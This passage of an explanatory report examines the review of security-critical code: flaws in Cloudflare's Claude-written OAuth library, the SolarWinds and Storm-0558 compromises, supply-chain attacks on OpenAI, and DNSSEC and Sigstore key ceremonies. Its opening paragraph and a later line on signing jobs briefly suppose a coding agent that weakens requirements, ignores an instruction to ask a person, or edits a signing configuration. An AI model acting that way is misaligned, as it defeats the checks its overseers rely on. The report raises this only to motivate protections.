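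An agent could also make its task easier by weakening the requirement. The tool instructs agents to ask a person before editing a requirement, but an agent can ignore that instruction. A repository can enforce the rule by requiring a code owner's approval for every change to the requirements files. Those files are much shorter than the code, so the owner has time to read them.

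## Cloudflare: security code written by AI and read by engineers

Most security code has no machine-checked proof, so companies rely on experts to read it. In 2025 Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, published a library for handling logins, written largely by Claude. In the README, the project's introductory page, Cloudflare denied that this was "vibe coding", meaning accepting an AI's code without looking at it. According to the passage quoted on Hacker News, "every line was thoroughly reviewed" by security experts, who also compared the code with the relevant standards.

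Kenton Varda, the lead engineer of Cloudflare's platform for running customers' programs, began the project expecting to laugh at Claude's code but changed his mind when he saw it. Posting as kentonv, he wrote that he did most of the work on about five days and that writing the library by hand would have taken weeks, maybe months. He called the project a nearly ideal task for AI because the standard and the platform were both well known.

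The library was about 5,000 lines long, including tests and documentation. One person could read that in about 17 hours at 300 lines an hour, so Cloudflare, unlike Meta and Anthropic, was not short of reading time. Fatigue from approving one request after another probably doesn't explain what its engineers missed.

### A print shop and a photo album

OAuth is a standard that lets one site act for a user on another without learning her password. Suppose Maya keeps her photos on a storage site and wants a print shop to print some. The shop sends her browser to the storage site, where she logs in and agrees to let the shop see the photos. The storage site sends her browser back to the shop with a short-lived code. The shop exchanges the code for an access token, a long random string that lets it fetch the photos until the token expires or Maya withdraws her permission. Willison (2007), in *OAuth*,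 repeated a comparison of OAuth to a car's valet key.

Cloudflare's library handles the storage site's part of this process. Its main use is in programs that give AI agents access to outside services. The code is critical because a thief with a stolen token can copy private data, and a rollback can't undo the copying.

### What the engineers corrected

The library's public commit history includes many of the prompts that the engineers gave Claude. Several concern private data that an application stores with a user's permission. The library encrypts this data, then encrypts the key with a second key derived from the user's token. Someone who copies the database should not be able to read the data without a token.

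Claude's first attempts did not achieve this. In one version, it saved an unencrypted "backup" of the data key in the same record as the data. An engineer asked whether this defeated the purpose and had Claude remove it.

In another version, Claude used a hash of the token as the second key. But the library used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it next to the encrypted data key, so a thief with the database could have read the ID and used it to decrypt the data. When the engineer pointed this out, Claude switched to a slow function designed to protect weak passwords. Nobody can guess a long random token anyway, so the engineer had Claude use a faster function that mixes the token with a fixed number.

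Specialists disagree about that fixed number, which anyone can read in the source code. *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*, published by Ory, which sells a rival product, treats it as a critical flaw. Neil Madden, a former security architect at an OAuth company and author of a book on API security, considers it fine. Madden has the better argument, because a thief who knows the number still needs the token.

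Few programmers could have made these corrections, but they were all to code that Claude had written. A reviewer also has to notice when code is missing.

### The check that nobody wrote

At the start of May 2025 Cloudflare disclosed two flaws in the library and fixed both. One concerned the address to which the storage site sends the browser with the code. The print shop registers this address when it signs up with the storage site. An honest request and an attacker's request differ in only one of these fields:

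| Field | Honest request | Attacker's request |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking (`client_id`) | `printshop` | `printshop` |
| Where to send the code (`redirect_uri`) | `printshop.example/callback` | `thief.example/callback` |

The storage site must look up the print shop's registered addresses and refuse any address that isn't among them. According to Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 redirect URI validation*, the address should match a registered one character for character.

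Cloudflare's library did not make this comparison when the request arrived. Suppose Maya has approved the print shop before and is still logged in to the storage site. She opens a malicious page, which sends her browser to the storage site with the attacker's request. Because the request carries the print shop's name, many sites would skip the consent question and issue a code at once. Her browser delivers the code to `thief.example`, and the thief exchanges it for a token that gives access to her photos.

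The library did check the address later, at the exchange. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this as a check against the print shop's list. The thief could probably have passed it by giving the shop's real address then, unless the shop also had to identify itself with its own secret. Cloudflare's fix added the missing comparison to the function that reads incoming requests. Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143* explains that the fix also added a test that submits an unregistered address and checks that it is refused.

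This rule is one of the best known in OAuth. The library's author added a note to the advisory saying that he "knew what he was doing but flubbed it". He said he had thought about the requirement a lot during the design, then forgot to make sure the check was in the code.

A missing check is easy to overlook because no line of code looks wrong. In the StrongDM example, a reader would have seen the line that fell back on a saved answer, but Cloudflare's reviewers had to remember the rule and search for the code that enforced it. The later check may have misled them, since anyone searching for `redirect_uri` would have found a sensible-looking comparison.

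The other flaw concerned PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which stops a thief from using a code intercepted on its way to an honest site. The print shop makes up a random secret and sends a hash of it with its first request. It sends the secret itself when it exchanges the code, and the storage site checks that the secret matches the hash. A thief who has only the code fails this check. But an attacker could make Cloudflare's library skip it, according to OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025). Cloudflare rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10 for severity, while stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider* lists it at 9.8.

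Even a working PKCE check would not have protected Maya from the redirect attack. The thief wrote that request himself, so he could have included the hash of a secret he knew.

### What Madden found during some meetings

In June, Madden skimmed the code during meetings and found further problems, which programmers debated on Hacker News in *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* (2025). One was that Claude's code, which generated token IDs from 62 letters and digits, picked some characters more often than others. To choose each character, the program took a random number from 0 to 255, divided it by 62 and used the remainder. Since 256 is not a multiple of 62, eight of the characters each have a 5 in 256 chance of being chosen, while the other 54 each have a 4 in 256 chance.

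This reduces the randomness of the IDs by less than 0.1 per cent, and Madden did not think anyone could exploit it. But it is a classic mistake, and he took it as a sign that experts had not really examined every line. One commenter was confident he would have caught it on a first pass, because a security reviewer starts with the places where a program uses cryptographic functions.

Madden also noticed that one developer had made 21 commits straight to the main codebase on the first day, with no sign of review. Commit records are a poor guide to what people have read, and the engineers may have reviewed the code afterwards. Either they read every line and missed these faults, or they read some lines less closely than the README suggested. Ory raises another possibility: an expert builds up an understanding of the code, and then the next prompt changes much of it. Even a line-by-line review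 would not cover code that Claude rewrote afterwards.

Some of the weaknesses came from the engineers. They chose a setting that lets any website call the library from a visitor's browser, which Madden found suspicious. Claude seems to have suggested supporting an older login method that the newest version of OAuth drops, and the engineers accepted the suggestion.

### Human authors make these mistakes too

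Madden thought the library was probably no worse than if a human had written it, although he knew many engineers who would have done better. At his former employer, ForgeRock, the OAuth code had hundreds of security bugs despite careful expert review and hundreds of thousands of automated tests on every commit. Other libraries have had similar gaps. In March 2025 the developer praboud-ant reported in */token endpoint should validate redirect_uri matches* that another library did not compare the address given at the exchange with the one in the original request. Authlib, a Python library that predates AI coding agents, has also kept adding checks that the standards call for.

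This is a fair defence of Claude as an author, but it does little to defend expert review, because experts had reviewed ForgeRock's code too. It also doesn't show that Claude and people make such mistakes equally often. Nobody seems to have counted the faults in comparable libraries, and people have had years to find the ones in older code.

Some Hacker News commenters thought reading code was a weaker safeguard than writing it. They argued that someone who writes a security check has to think through each case, while a reader tends to accept code that looks roughly as expected. That is plausible, but the library's author had thought hard about the redirect rule and still lost track of it.

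### Starting from the standard

The OAuth standards mark their requirements with the words MUST and MUST NOT. Madden thought the bare minimum was a test for each requirement, plus as many tests of abuse as the developers could think of. He found only tests of basic functions.

Cloudflare's engineers said they had compared the code with the standards, but checking each line for compliance cannot reveal a requirement that no line enforces. To find such a gap, a reviewer has to start from the standard, list its requirements, and record for each one the code that enforces it and a test that fails without that code. A reviewer who did this for the redirect rule would have found no code or test to record.

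This kind of checklist covers only what the standard covers. In October 2025 a contributor, roerohan (2025), reported a second gap in the redirect check. After the May fix, the library checked the address when a request arrived, then passed the request to the application to ask the user for consent. When the application passed the request back, the library did not check the address again. But some applications kept the request in a field that passed through the user's browser, where an attacker could change the address.

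Varda replied that applications were responsible for keeping the request safe, and that an attacker could register his own site. The maintainers merged the extra check anyway. roerohan had seen applications make this mistake, which a reviewer would not learn from the standard. The fix also shows that a public record of flaws can be incomplete, since stack.watch counts only the two from May for 2025.

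No AI audit of this library seems to be public, and nobody has compared how well a checklist, an AI reviewer and a second specialist find faults in it. The table gives rough estimates and includes the person's name where someone did find the fault.

| Fault | Checklist from the standard | AI reviewer | Second specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check of the address when the request arrives | Yes | Probably, if told to look for missing checks | Probably |
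| PKCE check that an attacker can skip | Only with a test that tries to skip it | Perhaps | Probably |
| Address changed in the user's browser | No | Perhaps, if it can see how applications use the library | Yes (roerohan) |
| Uneven token IDs | No | Probably | Yes (Madden) |
| Old refresh tokens still work | Yes | Probably | Yes (Madden) |

The estimates for an AI reviewer are for a current model, whose training should have covered OAuth's rules well. But the training of the Claude model that wrote the library must also have covered those rules many times, and the model still left out the redirect check. False alarms would also be a problem. After trying AI bug-finding on its own code, Cloudflare reported that AI scanners had made it harder to tell real vulnerabilities from noise. The library's repository has an AI reviewer called Bonk, which reviews a change only on request.

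An AI reviewer could also go wrong by believing the project's description of itself. Cloudflare states in a version of *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for coding agents, that the library enforces PKCE with a hashed secret. In May 2026 the bug hunter MarisollieNULL found that by default the library also accepted an older variant, in which the print shop sends the secret unhashed (*Read the Issue Tracker Before You Read the Source*). Four of Cloudflare's own services advertised this variant. Cloudflare keeps it on for compatibility with older software.

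The additional specialists who read the code did well for the time they spent. Madden needed only the length of some meetings, and MarisollieNULL spent about 90 minutes confirming two departures from the standard, although both were already public. Cloudflare could have paid for several such readings and still finished the library faster than by writing it by hand.

The second departure that MarisollieNULL confirmed was deliberate. An access token expires quickly, and the print shop uses a longer-lived refresh token to get the next one. Under OAuth 2.1, a site without a secret of its own can get a new refresh token each time it uses one, and the old one stops working. If a thief steals a refresh token, either the thief or the shop will eventually present one that no longer works, and the storage site will then cancel the permission. Cloudflare's library also accepts the previous token, so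 that a shop that loses its connection before receiving the new one can try again, but this lets a thief keep using the same stolen token indefinitely.

According to a comment in the code, this might break the rule, but no system with unreliable connections could follow it. Madden, posting as neilmadden-teya, objected in June 2025 in the issue *Allowing the previous refresh token makes RT rotation useless*, and mentioned that some other providers have tried a strict time limit on the old token as a compromise. No maintainer had replied when MarisollieNULL looked at the issue almost a year later.

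## SolarWinds and Microsoft: how signing has failed

Cloudflare's reviewers had the faulty code in front of them, but reading SolarWinds' source code could not have revealed the back door that the American software company's customers installed in 2020. Intruders had added it after the engineers finished their work and before the company signed the software.

### SolarWinds: a file swapped during the build

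Orion, the product they altered, monitors computer networks. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders studied the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could add code to an Orion build, the process that turns source code into the program customers run. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* reports that they added only empty classes, which do nothing, in that test.

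CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program that the intruders then left on a build server. It checked once a second whether the server had started to build Orion. When a build started, it compared the hash of one source file with the expected one and left the file alone if they differed, since replacing it could have made the build fail and engineers would have looked for the cause. Otherwise, it saved a copy of the file, put an altered version in its place, waited for the build to finish and restored the original. The intruders also switched off compiler warnings around their code.

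SolarWinds then signed the program as usual. One person could have read the back door's almost 4,000 lines in about 13 hours, but the repository never contained them. An HSM would not have helped either, because the company's own release process requested the signature and the intruders did not need to copy the signing key.

SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June 2020, and customers' computers correctly accepted the signatures. The security company FireEye uncovered the campaign and told SolarWinds on 12 December, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. Up to 18,000 customers had downloaded the back door. SolarWinds estimates the intruders used it against fewer than 100 of them. The company has an interest in reporting a low number, but it says government estimates agree.

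### Microsoft: a consumer key that opened business mail

A login token is a short signed statement that names an account and an expiry time. A mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so the user does not have to type her password for every message. Anyone with the signing key can make a token for any account the key covers.

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, forged tokens with a key Microsoft had created in 2016. It got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which called the break-in preventable.

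Microsoft had one signing system for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and another for business customers. The stolen key belonged to the personal-account system and should not have opened any business mailbox. But in September 2018 Microsoft had begun publishing both systems' public keys in one list, because customers wanted applications that accept both kinds of account.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how this led to the flaw. The company changed its documentation to tell programmers that they must also check which kind of account a key is for, but its own helper library tested only whether the signature was valid. When the mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made all the necessary checks.

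| Token | Does the signature match a listed key? | Is that key for this kind of account? |
|---|---|---|
| Business account, signed with a business key | Yes | Yes |
| Business account, signed with an attacker's home-made key | No | No |
| Business account, signed with the stolen consumer key | Yes | No |
| Personal account, signed with the stolen consumer key | Yes | Yes |

The mail system checked that a token's signature was valid, but not that the key behind it was the right kind for the account. It therefore accepted tokens for organisations' accounts that were signed with a stolen key meant for personal accounts. Checking the kind of key would have protected the 22 organisations, but not the 503 personal accounts, because the stolen key was the right kind for those.

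A reviewer of the mail developers' 2022 change would have seen a call to a Microsoft library for validating tokens, which looks correct. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to know what the library didn't check. As with Cloudflare's redirect rule, a test would have been more reliable. It could have sent a business mailbox a token signed with a consumer key and confirmed that the server refused it. Microsoft has since added the missing check to the library, so other teams no longer have to remember it.

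The other problem was that nobody had retired the key, which reviewing changes could not have revealed. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major outage linked to that process. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. The responsible teams received no automatic alert about the age of keys still in use.

Microsoft does not know how Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to establish how or when the theft happened. Microsoft suspects that the theft is connected to a 2021 break-in, when the same group got into its corporate network through an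 engineer's account. If the group took the key then, it still worked two years later, whereas the monthly replacement that the Board suggests would have made it useless within weeks.

The Board also suggests that cloud companies record every token they issue and check each incoming token against the record. A forged token would have a valid signature but no entry, so the server would refuse it even if nobody knew about the theft. Google already relies on this as much as it can. The method does not work for outside services that use a cloud company's logins.

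The State Department discovered the break-in. Its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers who paid extra. The alert had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway.

### OpenAI replaces its certificates twice

In spring 2026 OpenAI twice had to replace the certificates it uses to sign its apps. (Developers often use "certificate" to include its signing key.) On 31 March attackers hijacked a maintainer's account on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026).

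CPO Magazine reports that the poisoned version was available for three hours. In that time, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. The job was part of the process for signing Mac apps, including ChatGPT, and had access to the certificate.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. OpenAI found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificate anyway. Revoking the old one immediately might have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of its real apps, so it gave users until 8 May to update. Until then it relied on notarisation, Apple's automated check of apps distributed outside the App Store. OpenAI had blocked new notarisations under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake app signed with it unless the user overrode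 the block.

OpenAI blamed two faults in the job's configuration. The job referred to a component by a floating tag, which can later point to a different version, instead of by the hash of one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. With a minimum of one day, it would not have installed a version that existed for only three hours. But waiting also delays security fixes, and it helps only if somebody else discovers the attack first.

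A reviewer reading the configuration could have seen both faults, but not the malicious code, because the attackers had not yet published it.

OpenAI was still rolling out stricter settings when attackers published poisoned packages from another project, TanStack, on 11 May. The packages affected two employees' computers, neither of which had the new settings. The attackers then used the employees' access to copy credentials from some of the company's source repositories. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), those repositories contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows apps. OpenAI does not specify whether the attackers copied the certificates, but it replaced them all, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June.

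### Which code around a key is critical

Only some of these attacks involved the key itself. The others succeeded, or could have, through code that used the key or trusted its signatures. The table divides the system around a signing key into six parts, and a failure in any of them can make a valid signature worthless.

| Part | Example of failure | What a reviewer could see in a change | What a reviewer could not see |
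|---|---|---|---|
| Key storage | Microsoft's stolen key; OpenAI's certificates in source repositories | A key saved in a file; a setting that allows copying | A stray copy in a crash dump; an old key that nobody has retired |
| Service that signs | SolarWinds signed an altered program | Missing rules about who may request a signature and for what | That the file it receives differs from the reviewed source |
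| Whatever may request a signature | The OpenAI job that ran Axios | A floating tag; needless access to the key | What the tag will point to next month |
| Build | The file swap at SolarWinds | Edits to build scripts and settings | An intruder's program on the build server |
| Code that verifies signatures | Microsoft's business mail | A missing check, if the reviewer knows the rule | A wrong assumption about a library, unless the reviewer looks it up |
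| List of trusted root keys | No root list failed here, but Microsoft's shared key list caused similar trouble | A new key, or keys for different purposes in one list | Whether a thief has the secret half of a key |

People should read every change to the code and settings in all six parts, and a company usually has time for this. In the earlier example, agents write 20,000 lines a day for ten engineers. If 1 per cent of those lines fell into these parts, two engineers could each read all 200 in 40 minutes. An AI reviewer could read them as well, and in Microsoft's case it might have looked up what the library left out.

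The count is misleading if the signing job also runs thousands of lines from other people's packages. OpenAI did not write Axios, but while Axios ran in a job that could reach the certificate, it was as critical as anything OpenAI had written. The best remedy is to split the job in two. The first job downloads packages and builds the app without access to the key. The second, which is much smaller, takes the finished app, downloads nothing and requests the signature.

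An agent that can edit the signing job's configuration can obtain a signature without access to the key. That configuration therefore needs the same protection from agents as the files that control automated checks.

Companies can also reduce the damage from a stolen key by limiting what each key may do. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains how The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software update systems, does this. The key that has to stay online can only confirm that the list of files is up to date. To add a malicious file to the list, a thief would need a different key. Changing which keys count as valid takes several root keys, which their holders keep offline.

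The list of trusted root keys is the hardest part to check by reading, although it may be only a few lines long. A public key looks like a long random number, so a reviewer can see that somebody has added one but not whose it is. To find out whose it is, the reviewer has to compare it with a copy obtained from the owner through a separate channel.

### Building the same program twice

A company can catch an attack like the one on SolarWinds by building the program on two separate servers and comparing the hashes of the results before it signs anything. If an intruder has altered a source file on only one server, the hashes will differ. This check works no matter how much of the code AI agents wrote, because nobody has to read it.

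This works only if two honest builds produce exactly the same file, and many do not. A program that stores its build time will have a different hash if it is built at 10:05 instead of 10:00. Engineers can't tell from the hashes whether the files differ by one harmless number or by 4,000 lines of back door, so they have to remove every source of variation, for example by using the date of the last source change instead of the current time. A build that always turns the same source into the same file is called a reproducible build.

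SolarWinds adopted this approach after the attack, building its software in three environments with separate logins and comparing the results. The separate logins matter because the intruders had spent months in the company's network and stolen credentials there. If one administrator's password worked for all three environments, an intruder who stole it might alter all three builds in the same way. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes a later design that also deletes each build machine after its task, so that an intruder has no permanent place to hide a program like SUNSPOT.

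Two builds can also have matching hashes and still be wrong if they share a bad input, such as a poisoned package or a compromised compiler. Comparing builds doesn't detect faults in the source code either, so Microsoft's mail system would have passed this check.

Anyone can rebuild an open-source program and compare the result with the published file, but customers of a company that keeps its source secret have to trust the company's own comparison. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes running the build inside a protected area of a processor, so that the hardware can produce evidence that a given file came from a given version of the source. According to the paper, making a build reproducible usually takes a lot of time. Its method avoids much of that work, but users have to trust the maker of the processor.

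### Signed build records

A signed build record, also called build provenance, shows which source a file came from and which system built it. A customer's computer can check the record's signature and reject a file from an unexpected source or build system. This check would probably have stopped the poisoned version of Axios, because the attackers published it from a maintainer's account instead of through the project's normal build.

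A system called in-toto keeps a more detailed record that covers every step. Each step produces a signed list of the hashes of its input and output files, and a final check confirms that the lists are consistent with each other. Nesbitt applies this to the attack on xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. In 2024 a trusted maintainer of xz published a release archive with a script that activated a back door. The script was not in the public repository, so people who read the repository could not have found it. A rule that the archive must match the repository would have exposed the extra file.

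Records made by a compromised build system are no more trustworthy than the system. At SolarWinds, the server that swapped the file would also have held the key for signing the record of that step. Nesbitt therefore recommends requiring two independent builders to produce matching files.

The TanStack attack exploited this weakness. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that all 84 poisoned packages had valid build records. SLSA is a framework that grades how well builds resist tampering and, separately, how well projects control changes to their source. The attackers submitted a pull request to TanStack, and a badly configured job ran their code before anyone had accepted it. The code put poisoned files in a cache of downloaded packages that several jobs share. When the genuine release job loaded the cache, the attackers' code ran inside the job, read its temporary login token from memory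 and used the token to publish the packages. The build records correctly named TanStack's repository and release job.

npm's records meet the second of SLSA's build levels, which requires a hosted build system and a signed record. The third level also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache and that the steps of a build cannot reach the key that signs the record. SLSA argues that a system meeting those requirements would have prevented this attack. It has an interest in defending its framework, but the argument is sound, since the attackers needed the shared cache to get from the pull request into the release job.

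The table applies signed records and second builds to the five attacks. The answers for second builds assume that the builds are reproducible, the second builder has not been compromised, and somebody compares the results before using the file.

| Attack | Would a signed build record have exposed it? | Would a second build have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds: source file swapped on the build server | Probably not | Yes |
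| xz: script added to the release archive | Yes, if the rules required a match with the repository | Yes |
| Axios: package published from a hijacked account | Probably | Yes |
| TanStack: poisoned files in a shared cache | No, the records were valid | Yes |
| Storm-0558: stolen key and a missing check | No | No |

After the Axios attack, OpenAI added software to check the build records of new packages. This check alone would not have stopped the TanStack packages. OpenAI also set a minimum age for new packages, which was more useful because it does not depend on whether the build record is genuine.

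TanStack's own tests had also detected a problem. Both release jobs that published the poisoned packages ended with the status "failure", but by then the attackers had already used the stolen token. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by a failed job would have revealed the attack within minutes.

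## Root key ceremonies: the domain name system and Sigstore

The intruders at SolarWinds got their altered program signed automatically. Signing with the root key of the internet's domain name system instead requires at least nine people in a secure building, following a published script in front of cameras.

### What the root key signs

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. A resolver, a server that internet providers usually run, finds the address by querying a series of other servers. It starts with the root servers, which direct it to the servers responsible for .org. An attacker who can forge one of the answers can send a user to a fake site. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, adds signatures to the answers. The signatures form a chain of trust like the one for software certificates, and every resolver that checks them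 stores the public half of the chain's root key.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names, holds the root key. Verisign, the company that maintains the root's data, holds a working key and uses it to sign each new version of the data. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the root key signs only keys, and that Verisign replaces the working key every three months. A stolen working key would therefore be useful for a few months at most, while a stolen root key would work until the world's resolvers stopped trusting it.

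### An afternoon in El Segundo

ICANN keeps the root key in HSMs at two sites, El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia, and usually holds four ceremonies a year. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* documents the one in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, which authorised the working key for the last quarter of the year. (IANA is the part of ICANN that looks after the root.) IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who has to attend:

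| Role | Minimum number | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | The script, and a second key to every deposit box |
| Internal witness | 2 | Nothing; they watch and attest to what happened |
| Controller of the equipment safe | 1 | The combination to the safe that holds the HSMs |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 1 | The combination to the safe that holds the deposit boxes |
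| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | The key to one deposit box |
| System administrator | 1 | Repairs to the equipment |

Each site has its own seven crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

The ceremony begins with the safes. An officer's deposit box holds smartcards that help unlock the HSM, and it opens only with both her key and the administrator's. The cards never leave the site, so a burglar who takes an officer's key from her home can't sign anything with it. The cards and the HSMs are in sealed, tamper-evident bags, and participants compare each bag's serial number with the record from when it was last sealed.

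The administrator then starts a laptop from a read-only DVD and connects it to the HSM. Neither machine is on a network. Three officers' cards activate the HSM, and the administrator loads a file from Verisign that contains the public keys to sign. Verisign divides the coming quarter into nine slots of about ten days, with a separate set of keys for each. The laptop displays the dates and keys for each slot, followed by a hash of the whole file.

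The laptop also displays the hash as 32 words, because people find long strings of digits hard to compare. In Wessels' example on CircleID, from a 2022 ceremony, the list begins "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative proves her identity and reads the words aloud from her own copy, while the others follow on the screen. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign. The procedure also lets participants skip the reading if the software can trace the file to Verisign's previous one.

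Finally, the participants put the equipment and cards into sealed bags and return them to the safes. IANA publishes the script before the ceremony, and afterwards publishes an annotated copy, the logs, the laptop's operating system and the footage from three cameras. The August ceremony was scheduled for four hours. The logs of its four signing runs have time stamps only 16 minutes apart, so the participants spent most of the afternoon on other things, including destroying two old HSMs.

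### The new key of October 2026

Replacing the root key is harder than using it in an ordinary ceremony, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the public half of the new key before the old key stops signing. A resolver without it will reject genuine answers, and its users will lose access to websites.

ICANN had replaced the key only once before, in 2018. It put off that change for a year after seeing confusing signals in the root server system, according to *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (ICANN, 2018). The second replacement was slow too. The old key dated from October 2016, so it was about as old as the consumer key that Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft. ICANN generated a successor in April 2023, but then moved to new HSMs and had to generate another a year later.

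The 2024 key appeared in the root's data on 11 January 2025. Resolvers can get a new key through a software update, or accept it automatically after it has appeared for 30 days under the old key's signature. The wait gives ICANN a month to notice and respond if a thief with the old key tries to introduce another key. According to ICANN, more than 95 per cent of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted the new key by July 2026.

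In August, the participants signed one set of keys for the switch and three more in case ICANN had to delay or undo it. If many resolvers had failed in October, Verisign could have published one of the alternatives without waiting for nine people to travel to a safe.

The root began to use the new key at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese domain registry. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, after which it cannot return to using it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the old key's deletion for 29 April 2027 and the generation of another new key for the following day.

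### Sigstore and a threshold that every computer checks

A resolver checks one signature from one root key. The signature doesn't show whether three officers were in the room, so users have to rely on ICANN's locks, HSMs and witnesses. With The Update Framework (TUF), by contrast, the customer's computer counts the signatures.

TUF keeps the rules in a root file, which lists the trusted public keys and how many of them must sign. A computer starts with one version of this file and accepts the next only if enough keyholders from the old list and enough from the new list have signed it. If five people hold keys and three must sign, the other four can replace a colleague who leaves, even if she doesn't sign, but two keyholders can't take over on their own. The file also has a version number and an expiry date, so an attacker can't bring back an old list or keep a computer on it forever.

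Sigstore, a free service that much open-source signing depends on, including npm's build records, protects its own keys in this way. Developers log in with an existing account, receive a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and sign, so they don't have to look after a signing key for years. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. To check a signature, a computer needs the public keys of Sigstore's certificate service and its log, which it trusts because of the root file.

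Sigstore has five keyholders, and three of them must sign a new root file. Nesbitt notes that one of the original five, Santiago Torres-Arias, helped to create Sigstore and had also contributed to TUF. Someone with that experience is more likely than most to spot an odd root file. But people from one small community may also share tools and habits, which matters when calculating how much protection several signers give.

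### Three of five

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of compromising any one keyholder, by theft, bribery or malware, and that success with one doesn't make success with another more likely. There are ten ways to pick three keyholders out of five, five ways to pick four, and one way to pick them all. The chance that the attacker gets at least three is therefore:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

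That is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if one person held the only key. A higher threshold would protect better against theft, but it would also make it harder for the owners to sign. The last column of the table assumes that each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being ill, unreachable or without a working key on the day.

| Signatures needed out of five | Attacker can sign | Owners cannot sign |
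|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 2 | 2.3 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| 3 | 0.12 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 4 | 0.003 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
| 5 | 0.00003 per cent | 41 per cent |

Three of five is a sensible compromise. With ICANN's three of seven, the attacker's chance would be 0.38 per cent, about three times as high as with three of five, because there are more people to try. But three dishonest crypto officers would have only three deposit box keys. They would still need help from the administrator and the controllers of both safes, and the witnesses would have to fail to notice.

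ICANN has had trouble with availability. A broken safe lock once delayed a ceremony by two days, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community representative's account of the work. During the pandemic, when travel was difficult, ICANN twice signed three quarters' worth of keys at a single ceremony. This kept the root running but meant storing authorisations for up to nine months ahead. Seven other volunteers keep shares of a recovery key in places such as bank deposit boxes. If every HSM failed, five of them could help restore the root key from an encrypted backup.

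### When all the keyholders use the same software

The 0.12 per cent depends on independence, just as the sums for several AI reviewers do. Suppose all five keyholders use the same signing program, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has altered it. The total risk is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

The figure is now 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times the original, and almost all of it comes from the program. Requiring all five signatures would only reduce it to 1 per cent. Sigstore's keyholders sign on their own computers, which helps if a thief steals one computer, but they all use the same signing tool.

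The attacker doesn't need to alter the program if the keyholders sign whatever it displays. He could prepare a root file that adds his own key and lowers the threshold from three signatures to one. If the tool displays only "Sign version 12?", five honest people with secure keys may all sign. If they do, every computer will accept the file, and the attacker can then sign alone.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several people to approve large transfers, each with a separate hardware device. In February 2025, thieves altered the web page that showed the approvers the details, so that a transfer of control over the wallet looked routine. The approvers signed it, and the thieves took about $1.5 billion without stealing anyone's keys.

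To avoid this, keyholders have to see what changes between the old file and the new one, and check any new key with its owner. At least one of them should also use a program that the others don't.

### What the people in the room can check

ICANN's officers all watch the same laptop, so their number offers no protection against a fault in its software. Their checks are still useful, but each has a limit:

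| Check | What it establishes | What participants take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and serial numbers | Nobody has opened or swapped the equipment since the last record | The manufacturer delivered an honest HSM |
| The 32 words | The laptop has loaded the file that Verisign sent | Verisign put the right keys in the file |
| The published hash of the operating system | Outsiders can examine the same software | The software has no back door, and the DVD contains that version |
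| Dates and key numbers on the screen | The request looks as expected | The laptop sends the HSM what it displays |

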